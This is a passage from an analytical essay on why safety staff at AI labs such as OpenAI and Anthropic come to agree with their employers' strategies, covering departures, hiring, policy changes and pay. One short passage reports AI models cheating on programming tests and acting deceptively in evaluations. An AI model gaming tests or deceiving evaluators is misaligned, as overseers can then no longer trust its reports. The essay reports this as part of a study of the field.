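People who worry about what such departures do to a company often use the phrase "evaporative cooling". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, applied it to groups in a 2007 essay, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", to explain why members of some cults believe more firmly after a prophecy fails. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape from a trap, which lowers the average energy of the atoms that remain. Yudkowsky suggested that when a prophecy fails, the members with the most doubts leave first, so the average remaining member is more devout than the average member was before.

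Yudkowsky added a second step to selective exit, in which the departures change how the remaining members behave. The doubters had been arguing with the most fervent believers and holding them back. Once the doubters leave, the believers meet less resistance, and the most moderate of the remaining members are now at the edge of the group and may leave too.

At OpenAI, the doubters are the staff who reject the company's strategy, often because they fear AI more than their colleagues do. After the resignations of 2024, some people in the AI safety community said they were worried about evaporative cooling at the company. A few concluded that safety-minded researchers should take jobs there, because the people hired instead would probably be less worried about AI.

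Some evidence supports the second step. Campbell said she left partly because so many colleagues had gone, so earlier departures contributed to at least one later one. Kokotajlo said that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized" inside the company, and he warned those who remained about groupthink. But he also told Goldman that the exodus was uncoordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Separate reactions to the same events, such as Altman's return or the shortage of computing power, would also have produced a series of resignations, as Hirota's model of failed conditions illustrates.

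Superalignment's closure also makes departures harder to interpret, because members may have left over changes to their jobs, whatever they thought of OpenAI's strategy. An alignment researcher who was content with the company's plans in April 2024 might still have gone elsewhere in July to continue the same project with the same manager.

### How many would have left anyway

People regularly leave technology companies, so some of the 14 or so departures in Kokotajlo's count would have happened in any year. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) estimated retention at AI labs from a database of more than 650 million professionals. According to Dataconomy, the measure is the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, compared with 64% at Meta.

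If OpenAI's staff leave at a steady rate, 67% retention after two years means about 18% leave each year. A group of 30 would then lose about 4 people over the first eight months of 2024. Kokotajlo's count implies a loss of about 14, and if people left independently of one another, the chance of losing that many would be roughly 1 in 200,000. The conclusion would hold even if his count were quite badly wrong, since even 7 departures would be nearly twice the number expected.

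A second set of figures gives a similar base rate of departures. The data company Zeki tracks moves by AI researchers and advanced engineers, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI hired 5.7 of them in 2025 for every one who left. The ratio was 22 at Anthropic and 3 at Meta, while at DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* says OpenAI's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. Together, OpenAI's ratio and growth rate imply that departures in a year equal about 21% of the staff present at its start. This is a rough check, since the growth rate is an average over several years and the ratio is for 2025.

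Neither source measures safety staff separately. Safety researchers might normally leave more often than other employees, because universities, government institutes and non-profits also want to hire them. But their usual rate would have to be much higher to explain the loss of almost half the group in eight months, so ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for most of the departures.

That leaves about 10 departures above the expected number, and the view that dissenters left depends on most of those 10 having been dissenters. Take the invented team from the earlier example, with 15 supporters and 15 dissenters. If 4 people leave in the ordinary way, 2 from each side, and all 10 extra leavers are dissenters, agreement rises from 50% to 81%. Now suppose that only 3 of the 14 leave over disagreement and the other 11 leave regardless of their opinions. Three is the number of 2024 leavers who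 had publicly given disagreement or distrust as a reason by the end of August. Agreement then rises only to about 56%. The public record doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

There is also no published survey of what the 16 or so remaining staff thought of OpenAI's strategy, before or after their colleagues left. Leike's and Kokotajlo's statements make it likely that those who left agreed with the strategy less than those who stayed, but the size of the difference is unknown.

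### Staff who changed teams

Some people left safety work but stayed at the company, and others continued similar work after their team closed. Kokotajlo himself told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue related projects. A team's closure therefore doesn't mean that all its members left the company.

Two successive heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team left the role but stayed at the company, so a count of resignations would miss them. The team is responsible for tracking catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became, in his own description, an intern on a healthcare team. He said he wanted to get back to building things after years in management.

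Such transfers could make a safety team more uniform if the company moved critics elsewhere or they asked to move. Mądry's transfer alarmed one former senior employee, who saw him as the last person with real power in a safety role. But there is no public evidence that either Mądry or Candela changed jobs because he disagreed with OpenAI's strategy.

### Who filled the vacancies

OpenAI has repeatedly rearranged its safety work since 2024, and has filled some of the leading posts more than once.

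| Team or post | What happened | Who took over |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 | Schulman led alignment research until he left in August 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 | Other departments absorbed the work |
| Head of Preparedness | Mądry moved in July 2024 and Candela in spring 2025 | Candela, then several teams between them, then Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026 |
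| Mission Alignment | OpenAI closed this small team in February 2026 | Its head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist |
| Head of safety systems | Weng left in November 2024 and Johannes Heidecke in July 2026 | Heidecke, then Saachi Jain as interim head |

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that, as Heidecke left, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research lead. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, so he had been subject to any selection among OpenAI's staff for three years when he replaced Weng. Promoting insiders could reinforce the effect of selective exit, because the candidates chose to stay. But Scandinaro's appointment is a counterexample,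 and a promotion doesn't reveal what the new head thinks of the strategy.

A departure can also be temporary. Weng co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines after leaving OpenAI, then left it in the summer of 2026. Days later, *The Information* reported that she was returning to OpenAI, this time to work on AI systems that help improve later AI systems, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). If she had left in 2024 because she rejected the company's strategy, it would be strange for her to come back for this job. Her case suggests that outsiders should be slow to count people who leave as dissenters unless they have said they are.

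### Critics inside OpenAI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several OpenAI safety researchers publicly criticised the company while they still worked there. This does not fit the simplest version of the view, in which the dissenters left in 2024 and only supporters remained. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, collected some of their posts. Mikita Balesni gave AI a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say it. Jasmine Wang supported a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to pace the development of AI.

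Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed that petition. The figure covers the whole company, and those who signed did not necessarily oppose OpenAI's strategy. Someone could want every lab to slow down together and still think OpenAI should keep building models until governments act. Even so, hundreds of employees were willing to sign a request for outside limits on their industry.

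The three researchers had also joined after the departures of 2024, though Wang had been an intern at OpenAI in 2019. So even if most of the earlier critics had left, the company later hired people who were willing to disagree with it openly.

Around the beginning of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed all three. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company had suspected them of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that researcher to disappear. In a statement quoted by Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns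 or speaking out".

The researchers reject this account. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they say they acted within the company's working norms and were not the source of a leak to the press. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* sets out the different reasons they say they received. OpenAI told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an AI evaluation non-profit it had invited to investigate a serious security incident. It told Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang says the company gave her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked.

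An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed the three for their criticism or for mishandling information, because each side would have good reason to give its account even if it were false. There was a similar dispute over Aschenbrenner in 2024. Whatever the motive, the dismissals changed the balance of opinion among OpenAI's safety staff by removing three outspoken critics. Showing that the company dismisses critics at a higher rate than supporters would also require knowing how many supporters it has dismissed for mishandling information, which neither side has published.

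The former employees who wrote the letter had reason to be angry, but they said that before the dismissals staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that this was part of what made OpenAI special. They feared that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak. If they were right, outsiders would hear more agreement from OpenAI's remaining safety staff, partly because three critics had gone and partly because others had become quieter.

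David Robinson's resignation, which became public in the same few days, rejected OpenAI's strategy more directly than most of those in 2024. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he attacked OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He said AI labs should work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

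Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he had stayed through all the departures of 2024. At least part of his case against the company was recent, because he cited failures of its safety controls in 2026. He may have been a quiet dissenter for years, which would mean that the 2024 departures did not include every dissenter. Or he may have been a supporter who became disillusioned, and widely spaced surveys miss such people.

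Anthropic has also lost safety staff in this way. In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a single week with warnings about risk.

Robinson also described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He could say this after only three and a half years because OpenAI has grown so fast. A workforce that doubles every year quadruples in two years, so even if nobody had left since the summer of 2024, the people who were there then would make up only about a quarter of it. The safety teams may have grown more slowly than research and engineering as a whole. But unless they grew much more slowly, most of the safety staff an outsider could talk to in late 2026 joined after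 Leike and Kokotajlo left. In that case, how they came to be hired or what happened to them afterwards must explain much of any agreement they have with OpenAI's strategy.

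## The view that agreement is settled before the first day of work

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic. In Schneider's model, founders' goals shape who joins next, so Anthropic is the best place to look for agreement that existed before anyone started work.

Anthropic's founders agreed with OpenAI that somebody should build powerful AI. Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, had helped lead the team behind OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had argued for making language models larger as fast as possible while holding back their release. Four of the seven founders had co-written a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and size. The founders also thought AI was dangerous, and argued that a company that puts safety first has to build the most advanced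 models because safety researchers need access to them.

Anyone who accepted that argument could apply to Anthropic with a clear conscience, while someone who thought no company should build such models had little reason to apply. Many people who worried about AI welcomed the new company, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a following among them, recommended it to engineers. On this view, Anthropic's safety staff would agree with its basic strategy even if no dissenter had resigned and nobody had changed their mind since joining.

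Hiring can have a large effect because it has several steps, and the steps multiply. The formula for retention and odds extends to people who have not yet joined:

odds of agreement among new staff = odds in the field × application ratio × offer ratio × acceptance ratio

Suppose the field is evenly split between supporters and dissenters of the lab's strategy, and that supporters are three times as likely to apply, 1.5 times as likely to get an offer if they apply, and 1.2 times as likely to accept it. Multiplying these ratios gives 5.4 supporters hired for every dissenter, so 84% of new staff agree with the strategy on their first day. The lab's own choices account only for the difference in offers, which alone would have made the figure 60%.

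This makes staff agreement weak evidence for the same reason that selective exit does. In the earlier example, 60% of people would back a sound strategy and 30% an unsound one. With a combined ratio of 5.4, 89% of new staff would back the sound strategy and 70% the unsound one. This effect is harder to measure than selective exit because outsiders can count resignations, but even the lab has no list of the people who never applied.

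### Staff who move between labs

Several of OpenAI's safety staff have followed the founders to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI over its priorities, joined in May 2024 "to continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). Fortune suggested that distrust of Altman might be helping rivals recruit. John Schulman moved in August 2024. Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year at OpenAI, she led research on how AI models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems.

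Moves like these can make opinions more uniform within each lab and more different between labs, even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose labs A and B each have 100 safety staff. A releases its models quickly and B waits longer. At each lab, 60 people prefer their employer's policy and 40 prefer the other lab's. Then 20 dissenters from each lab move to the other lab. Agreement rises from 60% to 80% at both labs, although the 200 researchers are still evenly split between the two policies.

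The variance of opinion among all 200 people is 0.25 before and after the exchange. At first, 0.24 of it comes from disagreement within the labs and 0.01 from the difference between them. Afterwards the figures are 0.16 and 0.09. An outsider who visited only one lab would see a growing consensus, but only because some dissenters had moved to the other lab.

Both labs can become more uniform even if people move in only one direction. If 20 of A's dissenters go to B and nobody moves the other way, agreement rises to 75% at A and 67% at B. The same 20 people account for both A's exit term and B's entry term in the identity.

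Of the three real moves, Leike's fits this pattern best, because he had publicly disagreed with OpenAI. Schulman had praised OpenAI's support for alignment research, and he left Anthropic after only about six months, in February 2025, for Thinking Machines, a start-up that Weng had also joined (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). Vallone's research on users' mental health has little to do with the pace of AI development, so her move is weak evidence of her opinion of either lab's strategy.

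People also move in the other direction, as Dylan Scandinaro did when he left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes him warning that AI carries risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", so OpenAI was willing to give a senior safety job to someone openly worried. People who change labs can also make the labs more alike by bringing ideas with them. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and soon circulated a memo there in favour of building larger language models, as OpenAI was doing.

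There is no public count of how many Anthropic safety staff came from OpenAI or why. One participant in an online discussion of an essay by Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic's leaders, described the company as "peppered with" the kinds of people who had quit OpenAI in protest. The participant thought this would make it hard for the leaders to deceive their staff. The argument has some force, because someone who has resigned on principle is probably more willing than most to do it again. If they stay, outsiders have better reason to think they still approve of the company. But a lab with many people like this is also more likely to lose its dissenters if its strategy changes.

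### Joining with reservations

Some safety researchers refuse to work at any frontier lab. They argue that every such company speeds up the AI race, and that people who want governments to restrain AI development can press for it more effectively from outside. They also worry that a lab would limit what they can say in public, or that outsiders would take their presence as an endorsement. As a result, some of the firmest opponents of lab strategy never apply.

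Joe Carlsmith considered all of these arguments and joined Anthropic anyway. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, among other causes. He published a long account of his reasons and doubts in November 2025, shortly before he started helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Carlsmith wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals were building had at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might cause the disaster. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try to build it.

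Even so, he judged that Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, and he did not think the company should shut down while its competitors carried on. He also expected to be substantially more worried about losing control of AI than the typical Anthropic employee, and thought he might want stronger regulation than the company did.

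Carlsmith was certain that the risk was high, but he supported the company's strategy only with heavy qualifications. He was also unsure whether the job was right for him, and said he would leave if he decided it was a mistake. A yes-or-no survey on his first day would probably have counted him as a supporter and left out most of what he thought.

Carlsmith's case shows that people can join Anthropic with serious objections, but also how attraction narrows the range of opinion. Before accepting the job, he had found an answer to each argument for staying away. Someone equally frightened of AI who found even one of those arguments decisive would not have joined. So most people who join will already have concluded that a safety researcher can do good inside a lab.

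Carlsmith listed groupthink and intellectual homogeneity among the possible costs of so many safety researchers gathering at Anthropic, and accepted that he was adding to the concentration. He also pointed to people he already knew on its safety teams as examples of good work there, which fits Schneider's idea that job seekers are drawn to people like themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community, which makes it harder to find outside reviewers with no connections to the company.

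Carlsmith isn't a typical recruit, though. He was already well known for his writing on AI risk, and Anthropic agreed in advance that he could keep publishing on AI without its approval, except when he wrote about his work there. An unknown applicant with the same doubts might have had less freedom to express them, or less reason to write them down.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic also tries to choose people who share its values. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues, according to Axios' *Scoop*, published in August 2026. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than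 a fixed script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced.

The question about shares seems fairly new. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". Both accounts can be true if Anthropic added the question to an existing interview. In that case, the question cannot explain why people who joined in 2021 or 2022 agree with one another.

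The timing makes sense if the company's growth has changed who applies. Axios also reported, citing an unnamed source, that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. In 2021 Anthropic was a small company with an uncertain future. By 2026 some applicants were paying thousands of dollars for interview coaching in the hope of a much higher salary. When a job pays that well, wanting it is weaker evidence that someone shares the company's aims, so interviewers have to do the screening that self-selection once did by itself.

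The company's donation scheme may have had a similar history. An Anthropic employee has explained that relatively early staff could donate up to half of their shares, and the company would add three times as much. For later staff, the company only matches donations of up to a quarter of their shares. The earlier terms were particularly attractive to people who planned to give away most of their money, as many in the AI safety community do.

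It is less clear that the interview selects people who agree with Anthropic's strategy. The question about worthless shares tests whether a candidate would put safety before money. Ruth, the invented researcher who thinks her lab is making matters worse, would find it easy because she would be delighted if the company gave up the race. A supporter of the strategy might find it harder, believing that Anthropic's collapse would leave the race to less careful developers. A supporter who said so could appear to care too much about the business.

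So the question could favour dissenters, at least those who think the company should slow down. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the shares became worthless, and that they wanted to combine ethical conduct with a sustainable business. They thought the interviewer disliked this answer, though it is quite close to Anthropic's own strategy, which relies on commercial success to pay for safety research.

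The interview could also favour agreement. The question describes a decision by the company to stop, and tests whether the candidate would go along with it. It does not test what the candidate would do if the leaders decided to continue and the candidate thought they should stop. Interviewers might also prefer people who think as they do, including about strategy. Because the interview is now well known, coached candidates can prepare the answer they think Anthropic wants, which would weaken the interview's effect in either direction.

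Anthropic could find out which of these effects is strongest by confidentially surveying candidates about its strategy before the interview, then comparing the answers of those who passed and those who failed. It hasn't published such a comparison. The available accounts show that it tries to select for commitment to its mission, but not how many candidates fail the interview or whether those who fail disagree with the company more than those who pass.

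### Hiring at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There is much less evidence about how OpenAI chooses its safety staff. When it advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered a salary of $550,000, and Altman warned that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). The advertisement might attract people who are very worried about AI, people who want the money, or people with both motives. We can't tell from it whether OpenAI's interviewers ask candidates about the company's strategy or prefer those who support it.

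The three outspoken critics whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had all passed its hiring process. Unless they became critical only after they joined, any attempt by the company to avoid hiring dissenters is imperfect.

There appears to be no public account of Google DeepMind comparable to the one Axios gave of Anthropic. DeepMind's safety staff might have joined for its scientific reputation, Google's resources or its approach to AI risk, and each reason would imply a different degree of agreement with its strategy. The case for sorting at entry therefore rests mainly on Anthropic, which attracted people by promising to be different from other labs. The same process may not be equally strong elsewhere.

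### A change of strategy after people joined

If staff agree with a lab because they liked its strategy when they joined, a change in that strategy should cause disagreement. Anthropic made such a change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. An Anthropic safety researcher defended this approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* as more concrete than campaigners' demands for a general pause. A person who was afraid of AI could therefore take a job at Anthropic believing that the company would stop if the danger became too great.

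The new version dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular risk reports. Williams and Freund were unhappy that the pledge was gone but became more positive about the policy as a whole after studying it.

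The change separates two reasons for joining that had been hard to tell apart. Some staff may have joined because of the pledge, and others because they trusted Anthropic's leaders to make good decisions under any policy. Suppose 90 of 100 safety staff supported the strategy in January 2026, and 30 of those supported it only because of the pledge. By March, 60 would support it, even though nobody had left or changed their mind about AI.

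In the identity, that 30-point fall would appear in the persuasion term, because the same people gave a different answer at the second date. Calling it persuasion would be misleading, since only the company had changed its position. A survey can avoid the problem by asking about both the old and new policies each time.

No such survey appears to be public, so the best evidence comes from an argument in the comments on Karnofsky's post about the new policy. One commenter, aysja, said many people had relied on the pledge, including in career decisions. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples and could not recall coming across one himself. Another commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If that commenter remembers correctly, some staff believed in the pledge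 firmly enough to defend it to outsiders.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, sided with aysja. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, although he thought it better to admit this than to keep pretending. In his view, people could now only decide whether to trust the company's leaders. If he is right, people who join after the change probably trust them, so attraction may now produce agreement with the leaders' judgement more than with any particular rule.

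The pledge was never absolute, which weakens the test. Williams and Freund point out that the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. An applicant who read the policy closely would have known this, and could have accepted the 2026 revision without feeling misled. Another participant in the discussion had defended the earlier policy by arguing that governments would turn such commitments into law. They now thought this extremely unlikely, and accepted a new policy based on transparency instead. Political events had changed this belief, but their concern about AI could have stayed the same.

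A similar dispute had arisen earlier. At least two early investors in Anthropic left conversations with Dario Amodei believing that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic itself said advanced that frontier. When a critic asked several Anthropic employees about this, some replied that holding back had been a general aim at the time and never an explicit commitment. They may always have understood it that way, or they may have changed their view later.

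Karnofsky's career suggests another way staff and strategy can come to match. He helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the new version of its policy the following month. He says he never regarded a voluntary pause as a central goal. A year later the company's policy was much closer to what he wanted. Schneider argued that the people make the place, and a new employee with enough influence can change the strategy to match his views without anyone being replaced or persuaded to like the old one.

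Some Anthropic safety staff resigned publicly in 2026, but a few resignations cannot show what their remaining colleagues thought of the revision. Comparing staff by when they joined would be more informative. Those who joined between September 2023 and February 2026 did so while the pledge was in force, while later recruits could have known it was gone, although Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May. If the pledge was an important reason people joined, the earlier group should now support the strategy less than the later one. If both groups support it equally, the pledge may have mattered little to the earlier group, or they may have since accepted the new policy.

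## The view that staff are persuaded after they join

On this view, safety staff agree with their lab's strategy because they have seen it up close and found it better than they expected. A lab's leaders would probably like this explanation best. If Anthropic staff who joined under the old pledge now support the new policy as much as later recruits do, some of them may have changed their minds after hearing the reasons for it.

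Staff can also come to agree with the strategy for worse reasons. A new employee spends most of the day with people who support it, and may own shares that will be worth more if it succeeds. An outsider should give much more weight to agreement that comes from evidence than to agreement that comes from pressure, but both are persuasion and fall under the same term in the identity.

### Persuasion by reasons

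Insiders know a lot that outsiders don't. They can test models before release, read internal arguments, and ask the people responsible why the company did something that looks bad in the press. Suppose a lab publishes a safety report two weeks late. A journalist may suspect carelessness, while an employee knows that the testers found a mistake and insisted on repeating the tests. Someone who joined as a sceptic could reasonably change her mind after a year of learning things like this.

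Some of the internal argument reaches the public, but late. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revises a document written for Anthropic staff about a month earlier. It describes most current language models as fairly well aligned and warns that the hard part of the problem remains. The acknowledgements list 19 people, including Jan Leike, for discussion and comments. So an employee who disagrees with a colleague about the danger can argue the point in detail with people who have studied the same models.

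The best public account of a change of mind comes from Joshua Achiam, who later headed OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. In a series of posts, Achiam (2023) recalled that in 2019 he was a strong "No" whenever colleagues discussed selling AI products. He thought researchers should remove most of the risk from AGI before anyone used it, and he distrusted people who supported commercialisation, including Altman. In 2020 he told Altman in front of other staff that releasing something was a terrible idea. Altman had asked for his advice, but Achiam worried for a long time afterwards that he was in trouble.

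By 2023 Achiam thought the releases had done more good than harm. He had always wanted the public to have a say in how AI was used, but had never worked out how they could when only a few specialists understood the technology. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, they could see what was coming and argue about it. The releases had also taught OpenAI a lot about safety. These reasons answer his original objection.

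Achiam's account is less helpful on whether inside information persuades people. He said he would focus on things that outsiders could also observe, and anyone could see that ChatGPT had started a public argument about AI. His private conversations with Altman mainly supported his view that Altman was honest. He had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return as chief executive, wrote within days of that return, and disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success.

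Leike's opinion is better documented, because he was already writing about his optimism in 2022. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says that it was much less clear at the time how the technology would develop. Some early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, then behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations. By January 2026, with evidence from newer models, he had concluded that alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

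In his post, Leike seems to follow the evidence, including evidence against his own position. But he was an optimist before he joined Anthropic, and people outside the labs could study several of the models he mentions. The post is also mostly about how hard alignment is, and a person can become more hopeful about alignment and still think Anthropic is moving too fast.

People can also become more worried after joining a lab. According to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, some of the company's employees came to care about preventing human extinction only after they joined. Their change of mind about the risk doesn't show whether they approved of OpenAI's plan for dealing with it.

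Honest evidence can explain only a limited amount of agreement. Suppose a researcher gives a lab's strategy an even chance of being sound. She thinks that what she sees inside has an 80% chance of reassuring her if the strategy is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her confidence in the strategy should then rise to 80% if she is reassured and fall to 20% if she isn't. She considers the two results equally likely, so the average of her possible future views is still 50%. If she could predict that a year inside would persuade her, she should either agree already or be suspicious of the process.

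Everybody at one lab could come to favor its strategy for good reasons, since they all see the same evidence and the strategy may be sound. But if newcomers at every lab concluded that their own employer had the best plan, that would be much harder to explain, because the plans differ and at most one can be the best. No public survey has asked newcomers at several labs whether they think their employer has the best plan.

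### Persuasion by pressure

In an online exchange, a participant considering joining Anthropic gave three reasons why someone inside a company might share its views. People who wanted to work there may have agreed from the start, discussions with colleagues may have changed their minds, or they may be responding to what the participant called systematic pressures, such as a selfish wish to keep their income. If others found the participant's views surprisingly Anthropic-like after a year there, the participant would attribute this mostly to the first two reasons. The participant considered discussion broadly good and thought a history of independence would protect against the pressures.

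Another participant was unconvinced, replying that people who think they are special and can resist groupthink are often wrong, and that discussion can spread bias too. If most colleagues are there because they already agreed or gave in to the pressures, a newcomer will hear their opinions. Even if she refuses to let money influence her, she can still absorb the views of people it did influence.

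The earlier retention example illustrates how large this effect could be. It assumes that 60% of people would back a sound strategy and 30% an unsound one, and that supporters stay at 4.3 times the rate of dissenters. An undecided newcomer hears five randomly chosen colleagues endorse the strategy. If she ignores that dissenters were more likely to leave, each endorsement doubles her odds that the strategy is sound, and she ends up 97% confident. If she allows for it, each endorsement should multiply her odds by only about 1.3, which leaves her 81% confident. Even 81% is too high if the five formed their opinions by talking to one another. She may then pass her overconfidence on to newcomers who consult her the next year.

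The argument that staff are persuaded after they join does not depend on anyone being dishonest or greedy, which makes it stronger than the accusation that lab staff have sold out. Persuasion and selective exit can also work together, because the departure of dissenters changes what new recruits hear.

In the same reply, the participant described an influence that Schneider couldn't have foreseen. Lab staff increasingly use their company's own AI models to do parts of their thinking, and may repeat a model's opinions as their own. A newcomer who avoids using the models this way could still pick up the models' opinions from colleagues. The participant offered no evidence of how often this happens.

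Daniel Kokotajlo described something similar at OpenAI. He told Goldman that the majority's opinion and people's incentives both affect what counts as a reasonable view at a company. He was not surprised that labs conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race to AGI, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Staff under this kind of pressure might come to hold the convenient view without ever deciding to, because they would have to defend the alternative at length in every meeting, while the convenient view would pass without comment.

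*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises engineers not to work at frontier labs, adds that safety research can make the drift easier. Methods for controlling a model often make it a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, was both a safety technique and a breakthrough for commercial chatbots. A researcher who joined to reduce the risk of catastrophe could gradually move to work that mainly helps the next release, while still calling it safety work. The essay is an argument by a committed critic and doesn't compare anyone's views before and after joining.

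### Whether pay changes people's judgement

Jay Bailey, a software engineer who has worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes in *Jay Bailey's Shortform* how he applied for several jobs, including one on Google DeepMind's safety team. He believed he didn't care much about money, but as a precaution he promised himself and several people close to him that if he joined a frontier lab, he would give away everything he earned above what a lower-paying job would have paid. Almost immediately, he felt much less interested in the DeepMind job.

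He did not have an offer at the time, so the money was still imaginary. He could detect its influence only by comparing how he felt about the job with and without the promise, not by thinking about the job on its own. He concluded that feeling indifferent to money isn't a reliable sign that your thinking is unaffected by it.

One reader suggested another explanation, that the vivid thought of handing over a large sum had put Bailey off. Bailey also hadn't joined a lab, so his story is about attraction. It shows that pay affected his interest in a job, but not that it changes what people believe about AI. But one reason he hesitated was his fear that he might join, wrongly decide that alignment wasn't so hard, and end up doing harmful or useless work.

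An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company took the opposite view in the discussion under Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). The employee had made a binding pledge to give half the shares to charity, and couldn't recall ever thinking about the shares' value when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. Colleagues also planned to give large sums to similar causes, so anyone who cared about those causes would want Anthropic to do well commercially, even if they owned no shares.

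If that is right, Bailey's promise would remove only part of the incentive, because someone who gave away all the money could still want the company to make more of it for the charities.

The employee did not claim to be unbiased, but thought the shares had much less influence than friends, a secure and prestigious job, the pleasure of being in the know and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered ten times as much as the shares, in the employee's view. Another participant objected that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt the claim. Bailey's experience supports the objection, because he hadn't noticed money's influence on him until he made his promise.

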